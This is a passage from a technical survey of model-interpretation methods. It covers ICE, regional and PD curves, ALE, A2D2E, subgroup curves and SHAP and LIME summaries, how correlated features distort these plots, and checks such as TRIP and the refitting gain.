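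Their own method, REPID, instead starts with the rules, growing a decision tree to reduce the spread of one chosen feature's ICE curves.

1. Compute the centred ICE curves of the chosen feature.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the rows into those below and those above. Add up the squared distances between the ICE curves and the PD curve of their own part.
3. Keep the division with the smallest total.
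4. Repeat within each part.
5. Stop at a maximum depth or a minimum number of rows, or when a split removes less than a fraction γ of what the previous split removed.

The PD curves of the final parts are called regional curves. The share of the original spread that all the splits remove is a kind of R² for these curves, with the single PD curve as the baseline. Adding up the shares removed by each feature's splits shows which features interact with the chosen one.

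In the running example, the best first split for x1 is at x2 = 0. The slopes average 2.8 above it and 1.2 below it, and the spread falls from 1 to 0.36, so the R² is 0.64. Splitting again at x2 = ±0.98 reduces the spread to 0.12. Each of these two splits removes about 19% as much as the first, so the tree would make them with γ = 0.15 but not with γ = 0.2. Herbinger and colleagues use both values in their experiments and leave the choice to the user.

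The method works better for interactions that switch on and off. In one simulation, the slope of x2 depended strongly on whether x3 was 0 or 1, and more weakly on the sign of x1. For a random forest trained on 500 rows, the first split was on x3 and removed 83.5% of the spread. Two further splits on x1 removed another 14%, and the four regional curves together had an R² of 0.975.

The result was less clear-cut on real data. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest on records of 891 Titanic passengers to predict who survived. The PD curve for age falls until about 20 and is then flat. The regional curves show that the fall is steep for men in the middle and lower classes, while women in the upper and middle classes have a high predicted chance of survival at every age. Sex accounts for 28% of the spread, passenger class for 17% and fare for 13%. The R² is 0.64, so more than a third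 of the disagreement remains inside the regions.

Correlation between the chosen feature and the others doesn't affect the splits, but correlation among the others might. If two possible splitting features are nearly identical, the interaction could be attributed to either one. Decision trees are also known to be unstable, although the interaction shares in the simulations were stable over repeated runs.

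### Regions for several features at once

REPID finds separate regions for each feature, so ten plots could divide the data in ten different ways. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises REPID to a method called GADGET. The user chooses which features to plot and which features can define splits. At each step, GADGET chooses the split that minimises the sum of the spreads for all the plotted features. Its stopping rules are similar to REPID's. It also works with ALE curves and plots of SHAP values.

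A feature can be in both groups. If a split divides the range of a plotted feature, each region shows only its part of the range, and GADGET centres the ICE curves again within that part to keep differences in height out of the calculation. If the splitting features include everything that interacts with the plotted ones, enough splits bring the spread to zero in theory. Within each region, the model's joint PD function for the plotted features is then the sum of their curves.

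Their main illustration is a variant of the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues in which rising and falling ICE curves average to a nearly flat line. Here the slope of x1 is 3 or −3, depending on the sign of x3, and the model is a neural network trained on 500 rows. GADGET made one split, at x3 ≈ 0, which removed nearly all the spread for every feature. The two regional curves for x1 are lines with opposite slopes.

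In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) treat the same problem as a disagreement between explanation methods. Take the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A PD curve, which leaves out interactions, shows no effect for x1, while an ICE curve, which includes them fully, shows an effect of 3·x1·x2. If the data are split by x2, both curves show 3·x1 where x2 is 1 and −3·x1 where x2 is −1. GRANITE uses a decision tree to search for such regions, minimising the difference between two chosen explanations over all features. It can also reduce the difference between marginal and conditional averages.

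They tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three kinds of model. The percentages show how much of the disagreement between ICE and PD curves remained on test data, averaged over five runs:

| Model | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |

Herbinger and colleagues learned the regions on training data, so a flexible search alone doesn't explain the reduction. But bicycle rentals are a favourable case. Demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single yes-or-no feature explains much of the disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may need many regions. Three levels of splits can produce eight plots per feature.

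Their remedy is to split only to remove higher-order interactions, leaving pairwise ones in place. On the bicycle data, GRANITE then splits only on whether it is a working day, and a two-dimensional plot in each region shows how hour and temperature interact.

### What to do about a low Υ

With independent features, the ICE spread completes the information in Υ. The variance of the predictions divides into the variance of the feature's PD curve, its ICE spread, and everything that doesn't involve the feature. Dividing each by the total gives three shares:

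| Model and curve | Υ | Interactions with the feature | Parts without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10·x1 + x2, curve for x2 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2, curve for x1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2, curve for x2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| x1·x2, curve for x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The curves in the first and last rows both have a Υ near zero, but only the last one misleads readers about its feature. So the first step after finding a low Υ is to compare the ICE spread with the variance of the PD curve. If the spread is close to zero, other features are responsible for the low score, and the plot can stay as it is. The loan-duration curve (Υ = 0.077) might be such a case, but Szepannek and Lübke don't report how much its ICE curves differ.

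There is no established cut-off for the comparison. When the ICE curves are straight lines with normally distributed slopes, a spread of a quarter of the PD variance means that 2.3% of them slope in the opposite direction to the PD curve, and a spread equal to the PD variance means that 16% do. For other shapes, one can calculate the share of ICE curves that move in the opposite direction to the PD curve between two values of interest. A share of 2.3% might be acceptable for describing a model to colleagues but too high for telling individual applicants what would improve their score.

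With dependent features, the three shares no longer add up to 1, but the ICE spread still detects interactions. In the model x1 − x2, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, each curve has a Υ of −4 and a spread of zero, so the low score comes from the correlation rather than from interactions.

If the spread is large, the unnormalised H for each pair of features is a reasonable place to start looking for the cause. The splits of a REPID tree are a useful check because they don't depend on main effects. Estimating H takes on the order of n² predictions per pair, so with many features it makes sense to compute H²_j for each feature first and look for partners only where it is large.

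A two-dimensional plot is the right choice when one partner accounts for most of the spread and the effect changes gradually with it. In the running example, splitting into four regions still leaves 12% of the spread, while the joint PD function of x1 and x2 reproduces the model exactly. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, recommends looking at such plots alongside H in any case, because H has no critical values. In its example, the pair with the largest H, 0.535, has a plot that clearly shows an interaction.

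The surface includes both main effects, which can make the interaction hard to see. In the running example, subtracting the two centred PD curves from the surface leaves x1·x2, a saddle that the tilt of the full surface partly hides. For models with many features, Inglis and colleagues arrange the plots in a grid, with single curves on the diagonal and pairs elsewhere, or show only the pairs with a high interaction score.

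Regional curves are better when the partner is a category or acts like a switch, or when there are several partners that a single surface couldn't show together. Each regional curve averages over fewer rows than the original curve, so it needs its own standard error. A tree that tries hundreds of splits will find some that reduce the spread by chance, so it is safer to compute the regional R² on rows the tree didn't use, as the GRANITE experiments did with their percentages. If the R² is still low after two or three levels of splits, the regional curves still hide much of the disagreement that the original curve hid, and the ICE curves should stay on the plot.

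## Correlated features: how the plot goes wrong and how to detect it

Computing a PD curve means overwriting one column and leaving the others unchanged. When features are correlated, many of the resulting rows describe cases that rarely occur. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore advises against PD plots for highly correlated features, and adds that clinical features are often not independent. Following this advice strictly would rule out many sound clinical plots. For example, if a model has no interactions, its exact PD curves are correct at any correlation. Checking how much correlation affects a particular plot is more useful.

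Correlated features can cause two problems for partial dependence (PD) plots. First, the average includes predictions for unrealistic rows, where the model may behave arbitrarily. Second, the sum of the PD curves may no longer be the best additive summary of the model, even if the model behaves sensibly everywhere.

### Averaging over cases that don't occur

Suppose the two features of the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2, have a correlation of 0.9. Among cases with x1 = 2, x2 averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44, so 95% have x2 between 0.95 and 2.65. But the PD value at x1 = 2 averages over the x2 values of the whole population, and about 83% of those lie outside this range. At x1 = 0, in the middle of the data, 39% lie outside the corresponding range. Averaged over the x1 values in the data, the share is 53%, compared with 5% for independent features.

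This does no harm when the formula is known, but a trained model has only its data to go on, and the data may not determine what happens at such points. The product term can be rewritten as

x1·x2 = (x1² + x2²)/2 − (x1 − x2)²/2

At a correlation of 0.9 the two features are nearly equal, so the last term is small. Dropping it gives a rival model with no interaction:

h = 2·x1 + x2 + (x1² + x2²)/2

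On 95% of real rows, f and h differ by less than 0.4, while the predictions have a standard deviation of 3.2. With noisy outcomes, a learning algorithm could easily produce a model close to either one. But the centred PD curve for x1 is 2·x1 in f and 2·x1 + (x1² − 1)/2 in h. At x1 = 2, the curve is at 4 for f and 5.5 for h, and at x1 = −2 it is at −4 for f and −2.5 for h. The curves differ because the models' predictions differ greatly away from the data. For example, at x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, f predicts −2 and h predicts 6.

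Each curve is exactly right for its own model, but it depends partly on predictions for cases that will never occur, so it doesn't show only how the model treats real cases. For the same reason, someone could deliberately alter a PD plot without changing the model's predictions on real data.

### How trained models behave away from the data

Different kinds of model go wrong in different ways. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, simulated an outcome equal to x1 plus noise, with a second feature x2 that was strongly correlated with x1 but had no effect on the outcome. They trained 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks on such data.

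In the forests, x2 appeared to matter more than it should. At a point with a high x1 and a low x2, where there are no data, some trees base their prediction on x1 and others on x2. The forest averages them, so its prediction falls when x2 is lowered. The neural networks had no such consistent bias, but their predictions differed more from one another farther from the data. Retraining a network with a different random seed would therefore expose the problem, but retraining a forest probably wouldn't, because the new forest would make much the same error.

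*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* reports a similar result for nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average outcome of the most similar training rows. One simulation used 300 training rows and a true function of x1 + x2², so the third feature, x3, had no effect. The table shows the typical distance between the PD curves and the true effects, averaged over the three features.

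| How x2 and x3 were generated | Correlation with x1 | Error of the PD curves |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of x1 | 0 | 0.031 |
| x1 plus noise with standard deviation 0.1 | about 0.94 | 0.093 |
| x1 plus noise with standard deviation 0.05 | about 0.99 | 0.116 |

The curve for x3 had a strong linear trend where it should have been flat. This happens because the training rows lie along a diagonal when all three features are nearly equal. The rows closest to the point (a, a, b) then have all their features near (2a + b)/3, so raising x3 by 0.3 moves the prediction to rows where x1 and x2 are higher by 0.1.

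The second row of the table is the study's "low dependence" setting, so the simulation provides no evidence about moderate correlations. It also measures error against the truth rather than against the model. The nearest-neighbour model does respond to x3 when x3 changes alone, and the PD curve shows this correctly. This would be useful to know if the model might later be applied to data in which the features no longer move together.

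These problems can't be detected from a model's accuracy. Grömping trained two random forests on 2,000 rows from her example formula, with a correlation of −0.9 between the two features. One forest could choose either feature at every split, and the other had to use one picked at random. Both had an R² of 95.3% on the training data. On an even grid that included the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 133 and 336, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form.

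For the worse forest, the PD curve for x2 was almost flat, although the correct curve rises by 0.5 per unit. Each row's ICE curve rose near that row's real x2 value and fell elsewhere. The rising stretches were at different places for different rows, so at any given x2, more curves were falling than rising.

Grömping's analysis of 392 cars may contain a real example. A random forest and a linear model with a few interactions explained 87.9% and 87.6% of the variation in fuel economy, but their PD curves for horsepower differed. Horsepower and engine size have a correlation of 0.90. She thinks the curves probably differ because the linear model extends its interaction to combinations such as high horsepower with a small engine, where the forest's predictions level off.

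### When the curves stop being the best additive summary

The theorem that no additive function approximates the model better than the sum of the PD curves requires independent features. The running example shows how the plot can go wrong without independence, even when the formula and the curves are exact.

The sum of the PD curves, with the right constant, is 2·x1 + x2 + ρ. It misses x1·x2 − ρ, which has variance 1 + ρ². With normal features centred on zero, x1·x2 is uncorrelated with both x1 and x2, so the variance of the predictions is

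Var(f) = Var(2·x1 + x2) + Var(x1·x2) = (5 + 4ρ) + (1 + ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 this is 10.41, and the reconstruction score is 1 − 1.81/10.41 = 0.826.

The rival model h is also a sum of single-feature functions, and its only error is (x1 − x2)²/2. The difference x1 − x2 has variance 2 − 2ρ = 0.2. Half the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has variance v²/2, so this error has variance 0.02. With its constant adjusted, h therefore scores 1 − 0.02/10.41 = 0.998.

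The best additive function is almost the same as h. It replaces the product by ρ + c·(x1² − 1) + c·(x2² − 1), with c chosen so that the error averages zero at every value of x1 and at every value of x2. For a given x1, the product averages ρ·x1² and x2² − 1 averages ρ²·(x1² − 1), so c + c·ρ² must equal ρ, which gives c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, c is 0.497 and the remaining error has variance (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²) = 0.0199, so the best possible score also rounds to 0.998.

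| Correlation | Sum of the PD curves | Best additive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.896 |
| 0.6 | 0.845 | 0.966 |
| 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.998 |
| −0.9 | 0.436 | 0.994 |

With independent features, no set of one-feature plots could show the variance missing from the score. At a correlation of 0.9, that interpretation would be badly wrong, because one-feature plots could show almost all the variance. Selbæk and Hammer found signs of this on real data, where 48% of the surrogates they built from other explanation methods scored higher than the sum of the PD curves for the same model.

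The best additive function describes typical cases better than the PD curves do. At x1 = 2, a typical case has x2 = 1.8, and its prediction has a slope of 3.8 in x1. The x1 curve's slope at that point is about 4 in the best additive function and 2 in the PD plot. But at x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, the best additive function predicts about 5.9, while the model predicts −2. The best additive function also changes with the correlation, while the PD curves stay the same. A low reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the PD curves are wrong as averages of the model.

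### Counting the evaluation points outside the data

The most direct check for extrapolation is to count how many of the rows behind a curve are unrealistic. Hooker and colleagues did this visually, by drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value was within two standard deviations of what the row's other features would suggest. They knew the distribution because they had simulated the data. With real data, one has to estimate it:

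1. Fit a regression that predicts feature j from the other features, and compute the standard deviation of its errors on held-out rows.
2. For each row and grid value, check whether the grid value lies within two of these standard deviations of the row's predicted value.
3. Plot the share of rows that fail the check at each grid value, below the PD curve.

A share of around 5% is normal. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, this procedure would give roughly the exact value of 83% at x1 = 2. The procedure assumes the regression's errors have a similar spread everywhere. If they don't, one can measure the distance from each altered row to the nearest real row and compare it with the usual distances between real rows.

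A high share means the curve relies on extrapolation, but the extrapolation may still be accurate. For the model 2·x1 + x2, the share would be just as high and the curves would be exactly right. The next step is therefore to compare the slopes of the ICE curves inside and outside the realistic stretches. If the slopes agree, extrapolation has distorted the curve's shape very little. In Grömping's worse forest, the slopes have opposite signs.

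A difference in slopes can also come from a real interaction. In the running example at x1 = 2, the slopes average about 3.7 for rows that pass the check and 1.8 for those that fail. The formula is right everywhere in this example, but the PD slope of 2 still describes real cases near x1 = 2 poorly.

Grömping, like Hooker and colleagues, warns against repairing the plot by averaging only the realistic stretches, because this credits x1 with changes caused by x2. In the running example, the repaired curve would be at about 9.2 at x1 = 2. That is far from the PD curve, which is at 4, and close to the conditional average of 9.4, which mixes in the effect of x2.

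### A test for random forests

Permutation feature importance has the same weakness, because shuffling a column also creates unrealistic rows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call the methods that shuffle freely flawed for this reason. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a significance test for the problem in random forests. It works as follows:

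1. Add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1 to the data, and train the forest. This baseline column is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle feature j. Each altered row ends up in one leaf of every tree. Measure the average distance between the altered row and the training rows in those leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
4. For each row, subtract the baseline distance from the distance for feature j, and average the differences over the rows.
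5. Randomly swap the two distances within each row's pair, recompute the average, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are more extreme than the real one.

A forest predicts from the training rows in the leaf, so a large distance means that those rows are unlike the one the forest was given.

In one simulation, two of eight features were correlated. Their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The independent features had the same distribution as the baseline column, which may have made them easy to identify as independent. But in another simulation, where all the features were normally distributed, the two independent ones still had median p-values above 0.75. The test also detected two features that were uncorrelated but completely dependent, the sine and cosine of the same random angle.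 Results were unclear for features with a correlation of 0.25, where most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.8. Shuffling had inflated the importance of these features only slightly.

The test should also work for PD curves, because if the grid consists of the feature's observed values, a shuffled row is a random pick from the rows the PD curve averages over. However, the test gives one p-value for the whole feature, although extrapolation is usually worst at the ends of the range. With enough rows, even harmless extrapolation would be statistically significant. The forest with the added column also differs slightly from the forest someone wants to explain.

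TRIP also works poorly when there are many features, because the distances become similar. In simulations with up to 150 rows and 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose as features were added. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few nearly uncorrelated components. This can work for someone choosing how to build a model. But a PD plot of a component describes a new model trained on the components, so it can't show whether the original plot was sound.

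### The refitting gain

Selbæk and Hammer propose a check that works for any model and needs no estimate of the feature distribution. The additive surrogate normally adds up the centred PD curves as they are. The check instead multiplies each curve by a coefficient before adding them, with the coefficients fitted by least squares to the model's predictions on the training rows. The refitting gain is the resulting rise in the reconstruction score on held-out rows.

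When the features are independent, the sum of the curves is already the best additive function, so no choice of coefficients can improve it. Apart from sampling noise, a positive gain therefore means that the features are dependent or that something else, such as a coarse grid, has put a curve on the wrong scale.

Selbæk and Hammer tested this on their synthetic designs, averaging the results over ten independent draws of each. The table gives the gain as a percentage of the score before refitting.

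| Correlation between features | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (range over five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.20 (numeric outcome) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 59.0 | 3.9 | 38.0 |

When the features are uncorrelated, the gain from refitting is close to zero for three of the four kinds of model, however strong the interactions. For random forests, refitting makes the surrogate worse, probably because a forest's predictions are more extreme on its training rows than on new ones, so the coefficients fitted to those rows are too large.

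Analysts therefore have to calibrate the gain for each kind of model. One way is to simulate data with independent features and a similar number of rows, train the same algorithm with the same settings, and compute the gain many times. For the forests above, the normal gain is around −2%, so a gain of 0.9% at a correlation of 0.3, which would look negligible without calibration, is a rise of about 3 percentage points.

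Gains also can't be compared across kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.85, the same data gave gains of 59% for neural networks and 3.9% for random forests. These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. The neural networks' average score rose by 0.272 from 0.541, which is 50%, so the 59% is probably an average of ratios from separate runs. But the forests' absolute gain was also smaller, at 0.035.

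Selbæk and Hammer suggest an explanation but say they haven't tested it. A tree ensemble can only predict values within the range of its leaves, so its PD curves stay on roughly the right scale even when most of the rows are unrealistic. Neural networks and support vector machines are smooth functions that can return much larger or smaller values away from the data, which stretches or shrinks their curves. One coefficient per curve can correct such errors of scale. The scores before refitting are consistent with this explanation: 0.885 and 0.905 for the two tree ensembles, but 0.541 and 0.623 for the smooth models. After refitting, all four were between 0.80 and 0.95. A direct test would compare PD curves estimated from realistic rows with those estimated from unrealistic rows.

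In their results on the 13 real datasets, refitting the coefficients raised the average score of the PD curves from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. This doesn't support their conclusion that leaving the coefficients at 1 lowers the score by only 1–2% at the correlations typical of real data.

### What the refitting gain misses

In the running example, the refitting gain is exactly zero at every correlation. The surrogate misses x1·x2 − ρ, which is uncorrelated with x1 and x2. Both PD curves are straight lines, so changing their coefficients can't recover any of it, and least squares leaves both coefficients at 1. At ρ = 0.9, the sum of the PD curves still falls 0.172 short of the best additive function, because the part it lacks has the shape of x1² + x2² and neither curve has a squared term.

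Grömping's calculations show the same thing. When she leaves the product term out of her linear model, the fitted slopes are 6 and 0.5 at each of the correlations −0.9, 0 and 0.9. The PD curves have the same slopes, so there is nothing for refitting to correct.

A small change to the formula makes the gain large. In the model x1² + x1·x2, the PD curve for x1 is x1² and the curve for x2 is flat. The product x1·x2 is now correlated with x1², which the surrogate contains. At ρ = 0.9, least squares raises the coefficient of x1² to 1.9, and the score goes from 0.756 to 0.974. The gain thus depends on whether the interaction is correlated with one of the curves.

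This example also produces a gain without any extrapolation error, because the formula is exact everywhere. Selbæk and Hammer's synthetic designs also contain a squared term in x3 and products such as x3·x4. At a correlation of 0.85, a model that had learned their formula perfectly would have a gain of roughly 15% on the log-odds scale. So some of the gain in their experiment may not come from extrapolation, and the kinds of model may differ partly in how well they learned the products.

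A clearly positive gain, after calibration, is a good reason to stop treating the additive share as an upper limit. A gain near zero doesn't show that the features are independent or that the PD curves are the best additive summary. The comparison with a fitted additive model does test whether the curves are the best summary, and in the running example it would reveal the gap between 0.826 and 0.998.

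### The dataset that was left out

Selbæk and Hammer's averages leave out the worst failure in their study, because they removed the magic_telescope dataset after the PD curves of its support vector machine scored far below zero. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the risk their theory implies for PD curves when features are dependent. They note that their synthetic designs still include correlated features, and recommend that any study of such failures keep datasets like this one and report each model separately. But none of the correlated designs has an average score below zero before refitting, so they don't reproduce a failure of this size.

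Nobody has established what went wrong with the telescope data. Bad extrapolation is one possibility, but PD curves can fail this badly without it. One example is the model x1·(x1 − x2), again with a correlation of 0.9. On real rows x1 and x2 are nearly equal, so the variance of the predictions is only 0.21. The PD curve for x1 is x1², which has a variance of 2, and the curve for x2 is flat. Both curves are exact, but their sum scores −7.6. Refitting shrinks the coefficient of x1² to 0.1 and raises the score to about 0.1, so the refitting gain would have made the problem very clear here.

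The average of 0.702 for PD curves on real data therefore covers only datasets without a catastrophic failure. It is little help in judging a particular model with correlated features, especially a smooth one such as a support vector machine. The reconstruction score has to be computed for that model, and a strongly negative score should be reported rather than dropped as an outlier.

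## Whether other curves do better when features are correlated

When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the PD curves of the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2, reproduce 82.6% of the variance in its predictions, while the best set of single-feature curves reproduces 99.8%. ALE curves and smoothed SHAP values come close to 99.8%. But a curve can score higher because it describes the data instead of the model.

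### How an ALE curve works

The conditional average compares cases at x1 = 2 with different cases at x1 = 1, and with correlated features the two groups also differ in x2. Apley avoids this by comparing each case with itself over a short distance:

1. Divide the range of feature j into intervals with about equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, run the model twice, with feature j at the upper and at the lower edge of the row's own interval. Leave the other features alone and take the difference.
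3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right, starting at zero.
5. Centre the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

An ALE curve for the five example rows can use two intervals of x1, from −1.5 to 0 and from 0 to 1.5. Across its interval, the model's prediction rises by 1.5, 3.75 and 2.25 for rows A, B and C, and by 4.5 for both D and E. The average rise is 2.5 in the left interval and 4.5 in the right, so the curve goes from 0 to 2.5 to 7 before centring. Its slope is 1.7 on the left and 3 on the right, while the estimated PD curve has slope 2.2 throughout. The ALE curve bends because the model's slope in x1 is 2 + x2, and rows with a high x1 tend to have a high x2.

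With very narrow intervals, step 3 gives the average slope among cases with X1 = z, which is 2 + ρ·z. Adding up these slopes and centring gives

ALE1(x1) = 2·x1 + ρ·(x1² − 1)/2
ALE2(x2) = x2 + ρ·(x2² − 1)/2

At ρ = 0.9 and x1 = 2, the ALE curve has slope 3.8, which is the model's average slope over real cases there, while the PD curve has slope 2. When the features are normally distributed, the error of the summed ALE curves has variance (1 − ρ²)², compared with 1 + ρ² for the summed PD curves.

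| Correlation | Sum of PD curves | Sum of ALE curves | Best additive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.886 | 0.896 |
| 0.6 | 0.845 | 0.953 | 0.966 |
| 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| −0.9 | 0.436 | 0.989 | 0.994 |

The difference can be much larger. In the model x1·(x1 − x2) with a correlation of 0.9, the PD curves score −7.6 and the ALE curves score 0.83. Before centring, the ALE curves are 0.55·x1² and −0.45·x2².

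ALE also needs little compute, since it takes two predictions per row however many intervals there are. Grömping uses this to speed up PD plots. If the analyst first shuffles column j, so that it no longer depends on the other features, the ALE curve estimates the PD curve.

### The objection to ALE

ALE1 has an x1² term that is not in the running example's formula. The term comes from the interaction and the correlation together, so the same model has different ALE curves on data with different correlations. In Grömping's example formula, 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, the PD curve for x2 has a slope of 0.5 at any correlation. The slope of the ALE curve at x2 = 60 is about 0.1 at a correlation of −0.9 and about 0.9 at a correlation of 0.9.

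She considers this flaw serious enough to call ALE plots defective. She reports that Apley and his coauthor Jingyu Zhu defend the behaviour by arguing that nobody should expect a main effect to exclude an interaction with a correlated feature. She replies that the same argument could be used to defend the conditional average, which everyone rejects as a main effect. In the running example, the conditional average contains ρ·x1², exactly twice ALE's squared term.

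The objection is strongest for large changes in a feature. At ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve rises by 5.8 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2. If cases kept their x2, moving those at x1 = 0 to 2 would raise their predictions by 4 on average, and moving those at x1 = 2 to 0 would lower theirs by 7.6. The ALE rise is halfway between these amounts and wrong for both groups. For small changes, the ALE slope, unlike the PD slope, is right on average for the cases concerned.

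ALE has an advantage when a model extrapolates badly. The PD curve for the worse of Grömping's two random forests was almost flat, while the ALE curve had roughly the correct slope in the middle of the range. The ALE curve failed further out, presumably because few rows lay there. ALE also needs a feature's values to have an order, which categories such as a car's country of origin lack.

### How the curves compare in simulations

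*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, by Chang and Chang, introduces A2D2E, an estimator with the same target as ALE. It keeps ALE's intervals and accumulation but estimates each row's slope from more predictions. It places a small cube around the row, runs the model at every corner, and fits a linear function to the results. A cube has 2^p corners for p features, so each row needs 16 predictions with four features and over a million with twenty. A2D2E uses the same corners for every feature's curve.

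Chang and Chang tested the methods on six additive functions with a nearest-neighbour model. The truth had no interactions, so PD and ALE had the same correct answer. These are the typical errors for x1 + x2², the function whose PD errors appeared in the previous section:

| Correlation with x1 | PD | ALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.089 |
| about 0.94 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.083 |
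| about 0.99 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.091 |

With independent features, PD had the smallest error for all six functions. ALE beat PD on three of the six at a correlation of 0.94 and on four at 0.99. A2D2E beat ALE every time, and beat PD on four functions at 0.94 and five at 0.99. So even with nearly identical features, switching from PD to ALE did not reliably reduce the error. ALE avoids most of PD's extrapolation, but each of its averages uses few rows, and its curves varied the most between repetitions.

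ALE did much better on functions with interactions. For x1·x2 − x2·x3 + x4·x1, the error at the highest correlation was 0.80 for PD and 0.18 for ALE. Chang and Chang warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they measured the error against the main effects under independent features. But that reference is close to PD's target, so it should have favoured PD. All these errors are again relative to the true function, not the fitted model.

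The width of the intervals also affects the error. In a test on a known function that changes wildly away from the data, ALE's error fell from 80 with one interval to 4.6 with ten, then rose slightly to 5.0 with forty. With a single interval, ALE moves every row from one end of the range to the other and extrapolates as much as a PD plot. A2D2E's error was 3.1 with one interval and 1.6 with five.

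### PD curves for subgroups

One can also keep the PD curve but change the rows it averages over. Christoph Molnar and coauthors proposed the conditional subgroup approach, which *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) summarises. The analyst divides the data into groups within which the distribution of feature j is roughly uniform across cases, for example with a decision tree that predicts feature j from the other features. The analyst then draws a separate PD curve for each group, covering only the values of feature j that occur in that group.

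The subgroup approach resembles REPID, but it splits the data to weaken the dependence between features, while REPID splits it to separate ICE curves with different shapes. For the model 2·x1 + x2 with correlated features, REPID would not split the data, but the subgroup approach would still make groups.

Suppose an analyst splits the data in the running example into quarters by x2, with ρ = 0.9. The PD curves for x1 in the four groups have slopes of about 0.7, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3. The correlation between x1 and x2 falls to 0.37 within the two middle groups, but only to 0.71 within the outer groups. The outer curves therefore still involve some extrapolation, and removing it would take more groups.

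*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes such group-wise curves as true to both the model and the data, which seems fair if the groups remove most of the dependence. The method assumes that the data can be separated into such groups, and *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) adds that each group needs enough data.

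Grömping suggests a simpler version that groups the rows by ranges of one strongly correlated feature. She divided data on 392 cars into fifths by horsepower. Predicted fuel economy fell most steeply with engine size for the cars with the least horsepower, and hardly at all for those with the most. For her worse forest, three of the four group curves rose as they should.

### Turning SHAP and LIME into curves

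A SHAP value belongs to one prediction, so it takes an extra step to get a curve. With two features, the SHAP value of x1 is the average of its contributions when it enters first and when it enters second. In the running example, the marginal version gives

x1 first: PD1(x1) − average prediction = 2·x1 − ρ
x1 second: f(x1, x2) − PD2(x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2
SHAP value of x1: 2·x1 + x1·x2/2 − ρ/2

Hiabu and colleagues prove that a feature's marginal SHAP value is its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction involving the feature, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

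These parts can cancel. In their example, the model is x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 and the standardised features have a correlation of 0.3. When x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the SHAP value for x1 is exactly 0, because the main effect contributes 0.4 and the interaction contributes −0.4. This 0 doesn't mean that x1 had no effect on the prediction.

To get a curve, Selbæk and Hammer plot the SHAP values of the training rows against the feature and divide its range into 20 bins with about equal numbers of rows. They average the SHAP values in each bin, join the averages with straight lines, and centre the result.

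Binning averages the interaction share over the cases that occur at each x1. In the running example, this turns x1·x2/2 into ρ·x1²/2, so the smoothed SHAP curve is identical to the ALE curve and the set also scores 0.997 at ρ = 0.9. The two curves can differ for other interactions. For x1·x2², the coefficient of x1³ is ρ²/3 in the ALE curve and ρ²/2 in the SHAP curve.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model, usually linear, to the black box's outputs for slightly altered copies of the row. Selbæk and Hammer multiply each local slope by the feature's distance from its mean to get a contribution comparable to a SHAP value, then bin these contributions in the same way.

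They warn against a shortcut that skips the curves and predicts a new case from the summed SHAP values of nearby rows. A row's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so the shortcut only averages the model's predictions for the nearby rows. It would score the same with invented SHAP values, as long as each row's sum stayed the same. For regression, LIME's standard software stores the fitted coefficients twice, once with the sign reversed. Using the wrong copy turns every curve upside down, and testing the code on a model known to rise with a feature would catch this error.

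### Which curves reproduce real models best

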